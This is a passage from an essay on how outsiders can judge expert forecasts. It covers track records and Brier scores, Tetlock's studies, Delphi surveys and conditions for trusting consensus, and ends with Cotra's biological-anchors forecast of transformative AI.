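| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The person who claims certainty still beats the person who always says 50%, because he knows something about which events will happen. He would do even better if he lowered his confidence, and he can use his track record to work out by how much.

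The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare scores on different questions. In a desert town where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain every morning will score about 0.0475. That looks much better than 0.16, but her forecasts have no resolution. Her record is also weak evidence of how well she would forecast truly rare events, since hardly any will have happened. Published scores can also differ because some use Brier's original formula, which adds the squared error on the event not happening and so doubles every score for a yes-or-no question.

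### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring the track records of political experts. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) describes the aim as testing whether experts both "get it right" and "think the right way". He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as economic growth, wars and the stability of multi-ethnic states.

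Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, explains the book's method. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The experts rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10. Tetlock then scored them on calibration and on discrimination, which is close to what forecasters call resolution.

Most of the experts had doctorates, and on average they had twelve years' experience. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but only slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a probability of one third. Neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made a clear difference.

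Simple statistical rules that predicted a continuation of the recent past beat the experts, and more elaborate models beat them by a wide margin. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect more change in the short term than happens, which would help explain why the simple rules did so well.

The experts were also overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Their Brier score on such forecasts would average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if they had said 50% every time. If they had said 70%, they would have scored 0.21.

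People often sum up the study by saying that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The British politician Michael Gove cited it during the debate over leaving the European Union, when he said the country had had enough of experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this summary, as does the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". For example, a question about economic growth might offer three plausible ranges. If it had also offered growth of a million per cent, every expert would have ruled that out, while the chimpanzee would have given it a 25% probability.

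Caplan's objection is a good defence of expert knowledge, but it doesn't help experts in the comparison with the simple extrapolation rules, which wouldn't have predicted growth of a million per cent either. A better defence is that the experts had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, and many probably answered without much thought.

Some experts did better than others, and the difference was in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single idea, such as the power of free markets, while foxes combine ideas from several sources and are more willing to admit mistakes. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, whatever their politics. When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount required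 by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

Being open to many possibilities can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some of the experts for the probability that Quebec would leave Canada, and then asked them to consider many detailed scenarios. The probabilities of those scenarios should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

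The main study covered forecasts of up to five years. In a small side project, Tetlock had asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he could score in 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that the study had few participants, gave them little time to think and used a flawed probability scale. When they rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently, the specialists' advantage grew if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war. Because we see only one history, a track record based on a few large events depends partly on luck.

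### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study measured how well experts forecast when little depended on their accuracy. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, began a tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could become. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions over four years, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability would lie between 10% and 90%.

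Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. In the first two years, its best method of combining their forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Forecasts from the last days before a deadline, when the answer is often obvious, inflate that figure. Comparisons with other forecasts are more informative. The method scored 60% better than a simple average of untrained people working alone, and 40% better than the other teams.

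Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so they could estimate what helped. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave an advantage of about 10%. Training people to avoid common errors gave another 10%, and so did having them work in teams or bet in prediction markets. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35%, more than the other improvements together.

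Each year the project also took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Most of them did not fall back towards the average the next year, which they should have done if their success had been luck. In the second year the average forecasts of five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the targets IARPA had set for the fourth year. This is good evidence that a record on many short-range questions measures a lasting skill.

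It is harder to tell how much of the skill belonged to the individuals. Superforecasters worked with other excellent forecasters, and knowing that they were "super" may have made them try harder. Mellers and colleagues cite a study in which superforecasters outperformed American intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions. But *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a later review, revised one of its claims to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts instead of superforecasters. It also mentions another tournament in which the forecasters labeled "top" lost badly to a different team.

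### When early luck spreads

A long record is much better than a short one, and using a short one can do harm. *Track Records*, by the philosopher Huang, simulates scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once a round for 100 rounds, and some interpreted the results more accurately than others. They could all see how well the others had predicted the tosses. In one version the scientists used only their own evidence, while in the other they also moved their opinions towards those of the scientists with the best records.

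Copying the best performers made the group less accurate. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records only because they had been lucky, and the others adopted their mistakes. Once everyone held similar views, the records no longer showed who was right. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, it takes a great many tosses to distinguish a forecast of 70% from one of 72%. When the scientists waited until they had seen fifty tosses before listening to each other, the group's accuracy improved greatly.

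Huang's result is a warning for fields where experts copy whoever was right last time. It is less of a problem for a minister who only reads the records, because reading them does not change what the experts believe. But a short record may still reflect luck, and the experts' forecasts may be similar because they copied one lucky person.

### Does good judgment carry over to other tasks?

A record on elections and border clashes is more useful if the same skill works elsewhere. The reasoning problems that Mellers and colleagues gave to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates are a partial test of this. They formed part of two surveys. Several of the problems required people to combine a frequency with new evidence. In one, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer.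 The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.096}\approx0.078$$

or about 8%. Most people guess far too high because they forget how rare the disease is. Forty per cent of superforecasters got the answer right, compared with 18% of ordinary forecasters and 11% of undergraduates. On an easier problem about an HIV test the figures were 78%, 49% and 44%. Superforecasters who got such problems wrong were usually about as far off as everyone else, so the advantage came from knowing the rule and not from better guesses.

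In another task, participants put numbers on phrases such as "almost impossible". Superforecasters gave narrower ranges and distinguished more sharply between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Mellers and colleagues combined the measures in each survey into a single score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The separate skills correlated much more weakly with each other, at 0.20 on average.

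So good judgment seems to carry over to some extent. But the ordinary forecasters in the comparison had received no training in probability and worked alone, which may explain part of the gap. The tasks were also puzzles with known answers, so the results don't show that someone who forecasts elections well will also forecast the progress of a technology well.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

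In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. The atmosphere follows stable patterns, and a forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out tomorrow whether it rained. Mellers and colleagues list meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own fields. They also cite studies that found parole officers, judges and investment managers made inaccurate predictions.

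Political experts usually meet neither condition. Revolutions are rare and differ from each other, and an expert who predicts one may wait years to learn whether she was right. Even then she may not learn much from the result. Tetlock's experts often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but hardly any of them said the same about their rivals' failed predictions.

The two conditions are especially useful when an expert has no track record. An outsider can ask how often she has faced this kind of question before and how soon she learned the answers. If she has had neither practice nor feedback, her confidence counts for very little. An expert who meets the conditions may still have learned nothing, so a good track record is better evidence when there is one.

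### The reference class problem

An outsider who relies on past frequencies instead of the forecaster has to decide which past cases to count. Suppose a city plans to open a new tram line within two years. Of the last 50 tram lines built in the country, 20% opened on time. Of the city's own last 20 building projects, 30% finished on time. The construction firm has completed 10 projects, 70% on time. The new line belongs to all three classes, and the frequencies alone do not determine whether its chance of opening on time is 20%, 30% or 70%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

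One natural response is to use the most specific class available, since its members resemble the new line most closely. But specific classes are small. If the true rate in a class is p and we observe n independent cases, the typical error in the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That is about 6 percentage points for the 50 tram lines and 14 for the firm's 10 projects. If we narrow the class to tram lines that this firm has built in this city, there may be only one or two. If we keep narrowing it, the class contains only the new line, which has no outcome yet.

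Choosing a class therefore requires some idea of what makes projects late. The city's own projects are the best guide if delays usually come from its slow planning office, while the firm's record is better if they usually come from poor management by builders. The data-based standard thus needs some of the causal reasoning it seemed to avoid. It also leaves room for bias, because a forecaster who wants a particular answer can often find a class that gives it.

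The usual defence is that we don't have to pick one class. We can average the three frequencies, which gives 40%. If p_i are the m separate estimates, p̄ is their average and o is the outcome, then

$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the blend equals the average squared error of the separate estimates minus a measure of how much they disagree. If the line opens on time, the three estimates have an average error of 0.407 and the blend has an error of 0.360. If it opens late, the figures are 0.207 and 0.160. In both cases, the blend has a lower error than we would expect from picking one of the three classes at random. The best class will do at least as well as the blend, but we don't know in advance which class that is.

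Experience suggests that a blend of reference classes usually beats intuition, though the formula does not prove it. Tetlock's experts were less accurate than rules cruder than a sensible blend, and Mellers and colleagues report that simple statistical models have beaten human judgement in many fields. The Good Judgment Project trained some forecasters to look for reference classes and average several estimates, and they were more accurate than those without the training. An expert who relies on intuition also compares the new case with old ones, but she uses the ones she happens to remember.

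She should sometimes overrule the blend. If the construction firm went bankrupt last week, the line will almost certainly be late, whatever the frequencies were. But people think they have found such decisive reasons far too often. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the classes share. If the new trams depend on a battery that nobody has yet manufactured, and every earlier project used proven equipment, then 20%, 30% and 70% may all be too high, and so may their average.

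## The consensus standard: agreement among experts

A patient whose doctor recommends an operation may ask a second doctor. If the second doctor also recommends it, the patient will usually feel more confident, although she may know nothing about either doctor's past results and has learned only that two people who understand the subject agree.

Under the consensus standard, agreement among experts can justify a forecast. Outsiders constantly rely on this standard because it is easy to apply. A minister who can't follow an economist's model or check the accuracy of her earlier forecasts can still ask other economists whether they agree with her. But experts may also agree because they had the same teacher or fear for their jobs, so their agreement is only sometimes evidence that they are right.

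### Independent judgments add up

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose 11 experts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a government will fall within a year. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are right, and the chance of this is

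$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.75$$

If 11 experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. With 101 such experts the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

The 75% is an average over all possible votes, and a minister who knows the actual vote can be more precise. If the experts are equally reliable whichever answer is correct, each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) and each no divides them by 1.5, so only the margin matters. A minister who starts at even odds reaches 60% after a vote of six to five, the same as after hearing one expert say yes. A vote of eight to three takes him to 88%, and a unanimous vote to nearly 99%. Near-unanimity can therefore be strong evidence even if each expert is only slightly more reliable than a coin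 toss.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. This can easily happen when a field shares a mistaken theory. *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a review of the debate by the philosopher Boaz Miller, mentions the objection that it is unclear which real groups meet Condorcet's two conditions, or how anyone could tell.

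### Errors cancel

When experts forecast a date or a quantity, there may be no majority, so people usually take an average. The identity that showed why blending reference classes helps also applies here. The squared error of the group's average equals its members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts (their average squared distance from the group's average).

Suppose three engineers forecast that a railway tunnel will open in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and it opens in 2034. Their errors are 4, 6 and 16 years, so their average squared error is (16 + 36 + 256)/3 = 102.7. The spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from their mean of 2040, is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 = 66.7. The difference is 36, which is the squared error of the average forecast. The engineer who said 2030 did better than the average forecast, but picking one of the three at random would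 have given an expected squared error of 102.7 rather than 36.

This is a good argument for averaging experts' forecasts, but it doesn't show that their agreement is a reason to trust them. Averaging helps most when the experts disagree. If all three engineers had said 2050, averaging would not have helped, because the average would have been 16 years out, like each forecast. Averaging also helps little when everyone errs in the same direction. If the tunnel had opened in 2060, the squared error of the average would have been 400, compared with a mean of 466.7 for the individual forecasts.

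In practice, how well averaging works depends largely on what one averages. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 40 panels of at least ten experts each and compared their 10,189 estimates with known values. The average of a panel's best estimates was barely more accurate than a randomly chosen member's estimate. A few very large errors can make such an average inaccurate, and experts made them often enough that adding more experts did not help.

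Cooke also describes an earlier comparison of 49 panels, in which averaging the experts' best estimates gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. When researchers instead combined the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median, the mean error fell to 3.8 times the true value. It fell to 2.2 times when they gave more weight to experts who had done well on test questions. So even someone who relies on a group of experts has reason to look at their records.

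### People who respect each other should converge

Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner gave a different argument for consensus in a 1981 book. Each member of a group gives every member, including herself, a weight that expresses how much she respects that person's judgment. Her weights add up to 1. Each member then replaces her opinion with her weighted average of everyone's opinions, and the group repeats the process.

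For example, two doctors, Anna and Ben, each estimate a patient's chance of surviving the year. Anna gives her own judgment a weight of 0.7 and Ben's 0.3. Ben gives his own judgment a weight of 0.6 and Anna's 0.4.

| Round | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 1 | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| 2 | 56.6% | 51.2% | 5.4 points |
| 3 | 55.0% | 53.4% | 1.6 points |

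Each round multiplies the gap by 0.3, and the two estimates approach

$$\frac{0.4\times80\%+0.3\times20\%}{0.4+0.3}\approx54.3\%$$

Anna has more influence on the result because Ben respects her judgment more than she respects his. The argument for changing her estimate at all is that if she refused, she would be treating Ben's judgment as worthless, which she doesn't believe it is. On this view, two people who keep disagreeing have either failed to take each other's judgment into account or have no respect for it.

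One problem is that nothing in the calculation depends on the patient, so two astrologers who respected each other would converge just as quickly. It is also unclear why Anna should keep the same weights after the first round, since Ben's 44% already includes her original estimate.

Averaging forecasts can discard evidence. Suppose two doctors each start at even odds and reach 70% after separate, independent tests. Averaging their forecasts gives 70%, but each result multiplied the odds by 7/3, so together the results support odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

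Miller's review describes a dispute about what the model is for. Miller and the historian and philosopher Aviezer Tucker consider it irrelevant to real groups, whose members are neither fully informed nor perfectly rational. Luca Gasparri replies that the model describes how beliefs and trust develop within a group, which their own accounts do not. Even if he is right, the model concerns how experts should reach agreement, so an outsider who finds that they agree still has to work out why.

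### Followers and rumours

Goldman objects that Lehrer and Wagner's method counts followers as if they were separate sources. If a guru gives an event a 90% chance, four devoted followers repeat his figure, and an outsider says 30%, a listener who gives all six people equal weight reaches 80%. If she counts the guru and his followers as one source, she reaches 60%. She can't dismiss the followers as less reliable than the guru, because people who always repeat his opinion are exactly as reliable as he is. But their agreement adds no support to his forecast, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it.

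Goldman's likelihood ratio gives the same result, since a second expert's agreement raises the odds that a claim is true only if she is more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. Goldman calls anyone who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second expert's agreement is still evidence when it is only partly independent of the first expert's view. Suppose a colleague studies the first expert's argument and endorses it 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the first expert has moved a listener from even odds to two to one, or 67%, the colleague's endorsement moves the listener to three to one, or 75%. The listener would have reached 80% if the colleague had been fully independent and as good as the first expert.

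According to Goldman, a second expert can have this kind of independence in two ways. She can bypass the first expert, for example by running her own experiment. Or she can listen to his reasons, look for objections he missed and accept his conclusion only if it survives them. In either case, she might have noticed if he was wrong.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who doesn't know how the experts formed their opinions may treat those opinions as independent until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman thinks this is too generous, because the same third person has often influenced two specialists who have never influenced each other. He seems right, since most specialists in a field have read the same books.

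In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller argues that Goldman undervalues discussion by emphasising separate routes. Miller is right that scientists who criticise each other's work and divide up the labour often reach better conclusions than they would alone, but their opinions also become dependent. If twenty scientists agree after discussing a question for a year, it would be better to treat them as one excellent expert than as twenty good ones.

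### How many experts a group is worth

Shared influences matter most when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error averages zero over many forecasts and has variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, divided by n²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

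As the group grows, only the second term disappears. Suppose a typical expert misses the date of an event by 10 years. With 100 independent experts, the average typically misses by 1 year. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, it misses by about 5.5 years, and a million experts would hardly improve on that.

We can also ask how many independent experts would do as well as the group. Their average would have variance σ²/m, so the answer is

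$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of any size is no more informative than about three independent experts. Correlations of this size are ordinary. Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in where the true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty. If their forecast errors were equally correlated, a panel of 11 would be as informative as 2.2 independent experts.

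Experts who work from the same medical tests or stock prices tend to make similar errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) concludes that the best new source of information is accurate but as uncorrelated with the others as possible. Sometimes this makes it worth adding a less accurate expert. Suppose the first expert's forecasts typically miss by 10 years. If we add an equally accurate expert whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, the average of their forecasts typically misses by about 9.5 years. If we instead add an expert who typically misses by 12 years but whose errors are uncorrelated with the first's, the average typically misses by about 7.8 years.

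### How a Delphi survey works

When experts meet in a room, the most confident speaker may persuade the others, and people may be unwilling to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Researchers at RAND developed Delphi to avoid these problems. Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) lists four essential features of the method: the experts answer anonymously, they answer in repeated rounds, the organisers control what they learn about each other's answers, and the final forecast is an average of those answers.

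Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, illustrates the method with the question of how many people would be alive in 2000. In the first round, the experts give their estimates and rate their own competence. The organisers then tell everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the experts may revise their estimates, and they give their reasons. Those with low estimates might point to better birth control, and those with high ones to medical advances. In the third round, they criticise each other's reasons. They read a summary of the arguments on both sides before making their final estimates in the fourth round, and the median of these is the group's forecast.

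The experts' answers usually move closer together. In the early 1950s, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce a country's munitions output by a given amount. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at first, but about three times the smallest after five questionnaires.

But convergence is a poor sign of accuracy. In 1964, RAND ran an experiment with almanac questions, whose answers the researchers could look up. One group answered over four rounds with feedback, while another answered twice without it. The feedback group reached closer agreement, but Brown reports that its estimates were no more accurate than the other group's second answers. Experts who see the median and move towards it are doing roughly what Anna and Ben did. Only their first answers are independent, so their later agreement is not a second piece of evidence.

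### Does Delphi make forecasts more accurate?

Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with simple averages of judgments from people who never interacted, and with ordinary meetings. Delphi did better than the averages in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than the meetings in five studies and worse in one, with a few ties or mixed results.

These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported statistically significant gains across rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. Many of the participants were students, and many of the questions were about known facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter. In one study, Delphi groups beat face-to-face groups on almanac questions but did worse on forecasts. In another, Delphi improved people's answers about when an event would happen but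 not about whether it would.

In one Delphi experiment, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. Rowe and Wright found that people who saw only the reasons for others' forecasts changed their own less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. They therefore recommend giving the panel everyone's reasons along with the average. They also recommend choosing between 5 and 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge, and stopping when the answers are stable, even if people still disagree, rather than adding rounds to force a consensus.

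Sackman, who worked at RAND, where Delphi was developed, examined about 150 studies in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He found vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and no systematic way of choosing experts. In many cases, experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable answers. He described the resulting agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommended that governments and companies stop using Delphi until someone had validated it.

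Sackman admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He had also not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. The studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed partly address his criticism, since they suggest that Delphi is usually at least as good as a meeting or a simple average, which is a reason to use it if one has to rely on expert judgment. But they don't show that a panel's forecast is probably right, and they give no reason to trust it more when the panel's members end up close together.

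### Must real experts agree?

James Shanteau, an American psychologist who studied expert judgment, challenged the common assumption that if two supposed experts disagree, at least one of them isn't really an expert. He pointed out that professionals in some fields disagree a great deal. Researchers found correlations below 0.40 between the judgments of different stockbrokers, and between those of different clinical psychologists. Auditors agreed much more, with correlations of about 0.7 in three studies.

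The assumption also has a philosophical version, which Lackey argues against in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. On this version, when two experts disagree but consider each other equally likely to be right, neither has any reason to prefer her own view, so neither knows the answer. If being an expert requires knowledge, a field full of such disagreements would have no experts.

One reply that Lackey discusses uses Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions. Economists may disagree about a primary question, such as whether a recession is coming, while agreeing about secondary questions, such as what the evidence is and which arguments matter. Their knowledge of the secondary questions is still expertise, though it may not tell a minister whether to expect a recession. Another reply is that an expert need only be a reliable source of correct answers. One side of a dispute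 could meet this condition even if the other side never accepts that it does. Outsiders might be unable to tell which side that is, but in forecasting they can eventually compare both sides' predictions with what happened.

Probability forecasts provide another reason to reject the assumption. One weather forecaster may give a 70% chance of rain because she has looked at satellite images, while another says 40% because he has looked at pressure readings. Both can be perfectly calibrated over the year, and each may be fully justified given the evidence they have. They disagree because they know different things, so it is useful to consult both.

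Agreement can also come from training. One of Shanteau's students compared accounting students, more senior auditors and partners in audit firms. The average correlation between two people's judgments was 0.66 among the students, 0.76 among the auditors and 0.83 among the partners. Experience may have taught the partners to make better judgments or only the habits of their profession, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

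In their 2004 chapter "The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency", Shanteau and David Weiss proposed judging an expert by whether she gives similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. An outsider can check this without knowing the correct answers. It is a sensible minimum, since a doctor who reads the same scan differently each morning can't be reliable. But passing this test doesn't guarantee accuracy. A scale that always adds two kilograms is consistent and distinguishes heavy objects from light ones, though every reading is wrong.

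Data from Cooke's panels support Shanteau's doubts. When panel members' best estimates disagreed more, the members were somewhat better calibrated, though the panel's average estimates had larger errors. Cooke also found that the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the best calibrated in panels that were well calibrated as a whole, but the worst calibrated in other panels. An expert's agreement with her colleagues is therefore a good sign only if those colleagues are well calibrated, which is what an outsider usually wants to find out.

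### When agreement indicates knowledge

Miller treats a consensus as a fact that needs an explanation. We may infer that the experts know something only if their knowledge explains their agreement better than anything else does. He considers three rival explanations.

Experts may agree on the right answer by luck, as someone may read the right time from a stopped clock. They may also suffer what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, where misleading evidence or a shared prejudice keeps leading careful people to the wrong answer. Finally, they may have decided to hide their disagreements. In 1956, leading geneticists signed a report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the dangers of radiation. They disagreed about what doses were safe, but hid this because they feared that physicists would claim authority over the subject and that the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

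Miller proposes three conditions that together make these explanations unlikely. The first, which he calls social calibration, requires the experts to share basic standards of evidence and to mean the same thing by their words. It is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. Agreement can't show that people know something if it depends on them interpreting the same words differently. For example, delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo agreed on a document partly because they could interpret phrases like "reproductive rights" in different ways.

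The second condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. The third is social diversity, which means that the people who agree should differ in their interests, employers and political views. Miller imagines that laboratory experiments, animal studies and population surveys all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If tobacco companies had paid for all of them, we should still be suspicious, despite the variety of the evidence. We would want agreement from publicly funded researchers, and from both smokers and non-smokers.

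He does not require unanimity. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does. The conditions can be met to different degrees, and the better a consensus meets them, the more likely it is to reflect knowledge.

Tucker earlier proposed that a consensus probably reflects knowledge if nobody coerced the experts, the group is large, and its members share no bias or interest that would explain their agreement. Under Stalin, for example, Soviet biologists risked being sent to a labour camp if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theories, so their agreement was little evidence that the theories were true. Miller replies that people can also reach the same false belief from different biases. One economist may predict a boom because he works for a bank, another because she supports the government, and a third because optimists get invited to conferences. No single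 bias explains their agreement, but the agreement is still not a sign of knowledge.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that a consensus needs social diversity in principle. He thinks strict methods for assessing evidence can prevent biased interpretations, and too much diversity can make it harder for a group to agree on an assessment. Miller could answer that outsiders can find out who employs the experts, but often can't tell whether the experts applied their methods strictly. Diversity therefore remains a useful sign for someone in the minister's position, even if Stegenga is right that it isn't necessary in principle.

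Miller was writing about scientific theories, but his conditions also fit forecasts. If a panel agrees that a volcano will probably erupt within five years, its members should first have agreed on whether a small release of ash counts as an eruption. The forecast is better supported if seismologists, chemists who measure escaping gas and surveyors who track the swelling of the ground all reached it from their own data. It also helps if the members have competing interests, for example if some work for the local tourist board and others for an agency that would gain funds from an alarm.

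Consilience and diversity make it less likely that the experts' errors are correlated, but they don't show that any of the experts can predict eruptions. If volcanoes often swell and release gas for decades without erupting, all three groups may read their instruments correctly and still be wrong about the next five years. To find out, one would have to check how often such signs have preceded an eruption.

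## Can a model justify a date for advanced AI?

Nobody has built an AI system that can do everything a scientist or an engineer does, so forecasters have no past cases to base a date on. Some have instead tried to derive the date, as an astronomer derives an asteroid's path from the law of gravity. The closest thing they have to such a law is a rough pattern: AI systems have become more capable as developers have used more computation to train them.

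### From the human brain to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then an analyst at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when someone would be able to afford that much.

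She began with a central estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second. She assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution, so a transformative system would need about 10¹⁶ operations to do what a person does in one second.

She next estimated the system's size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Existing AI systems perform a fairly stable number of operations per parameter, so she divided 10¹⁶ by about 30 to get 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

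She could then estimate the computation needed for training:

$$\text{training computation}=F\times H\times KP^{\alpha}$$

Here F is the 10¹⁶ operations per second, P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimated from how existing systems learn. H is the length of one example in seconds, which depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on whether it acted well. A system that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, but one that plans a research project may get none for months.

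Suppose the system needs 3 × 10¹³ examples. Training takes about 10³¹ operations if each example lasts 30 seconds, and about 10³⁷ if each lasts a year. Cotra called this length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty, and her median estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations depending on its value.

She compared these estimates with three others, also taken from biology, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

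| Anchor | What the training computation depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized system that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized system that learns from examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
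| Long horizon | A brain-sized system that learns from examples lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors | 10% |

The evolution anchor shows how rough some of these figures were. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any one time. If each performed 10⁴ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

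Finally, Cotra projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how fast chips would get cheaper, and how much companies would spend. The forecast date is when companies can afford the computation needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Anyone can check the multiplication, but the probabilities in the table come from Cotra's judgement. She wrote that they depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Readers therefore have to trust her for some of the derivation's premises, and the experienced physician's forecast has the same weakness.

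### One wrong input

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at about 15%. She raised her estimate partly because she decided that her earlier threshold for transformative AI was too high. She now thought that an AI system that automated most AI research could transform the world before any system could do all of science.

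A larger error was in the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra expected effective computation, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was close on spending and the price of chips. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year.

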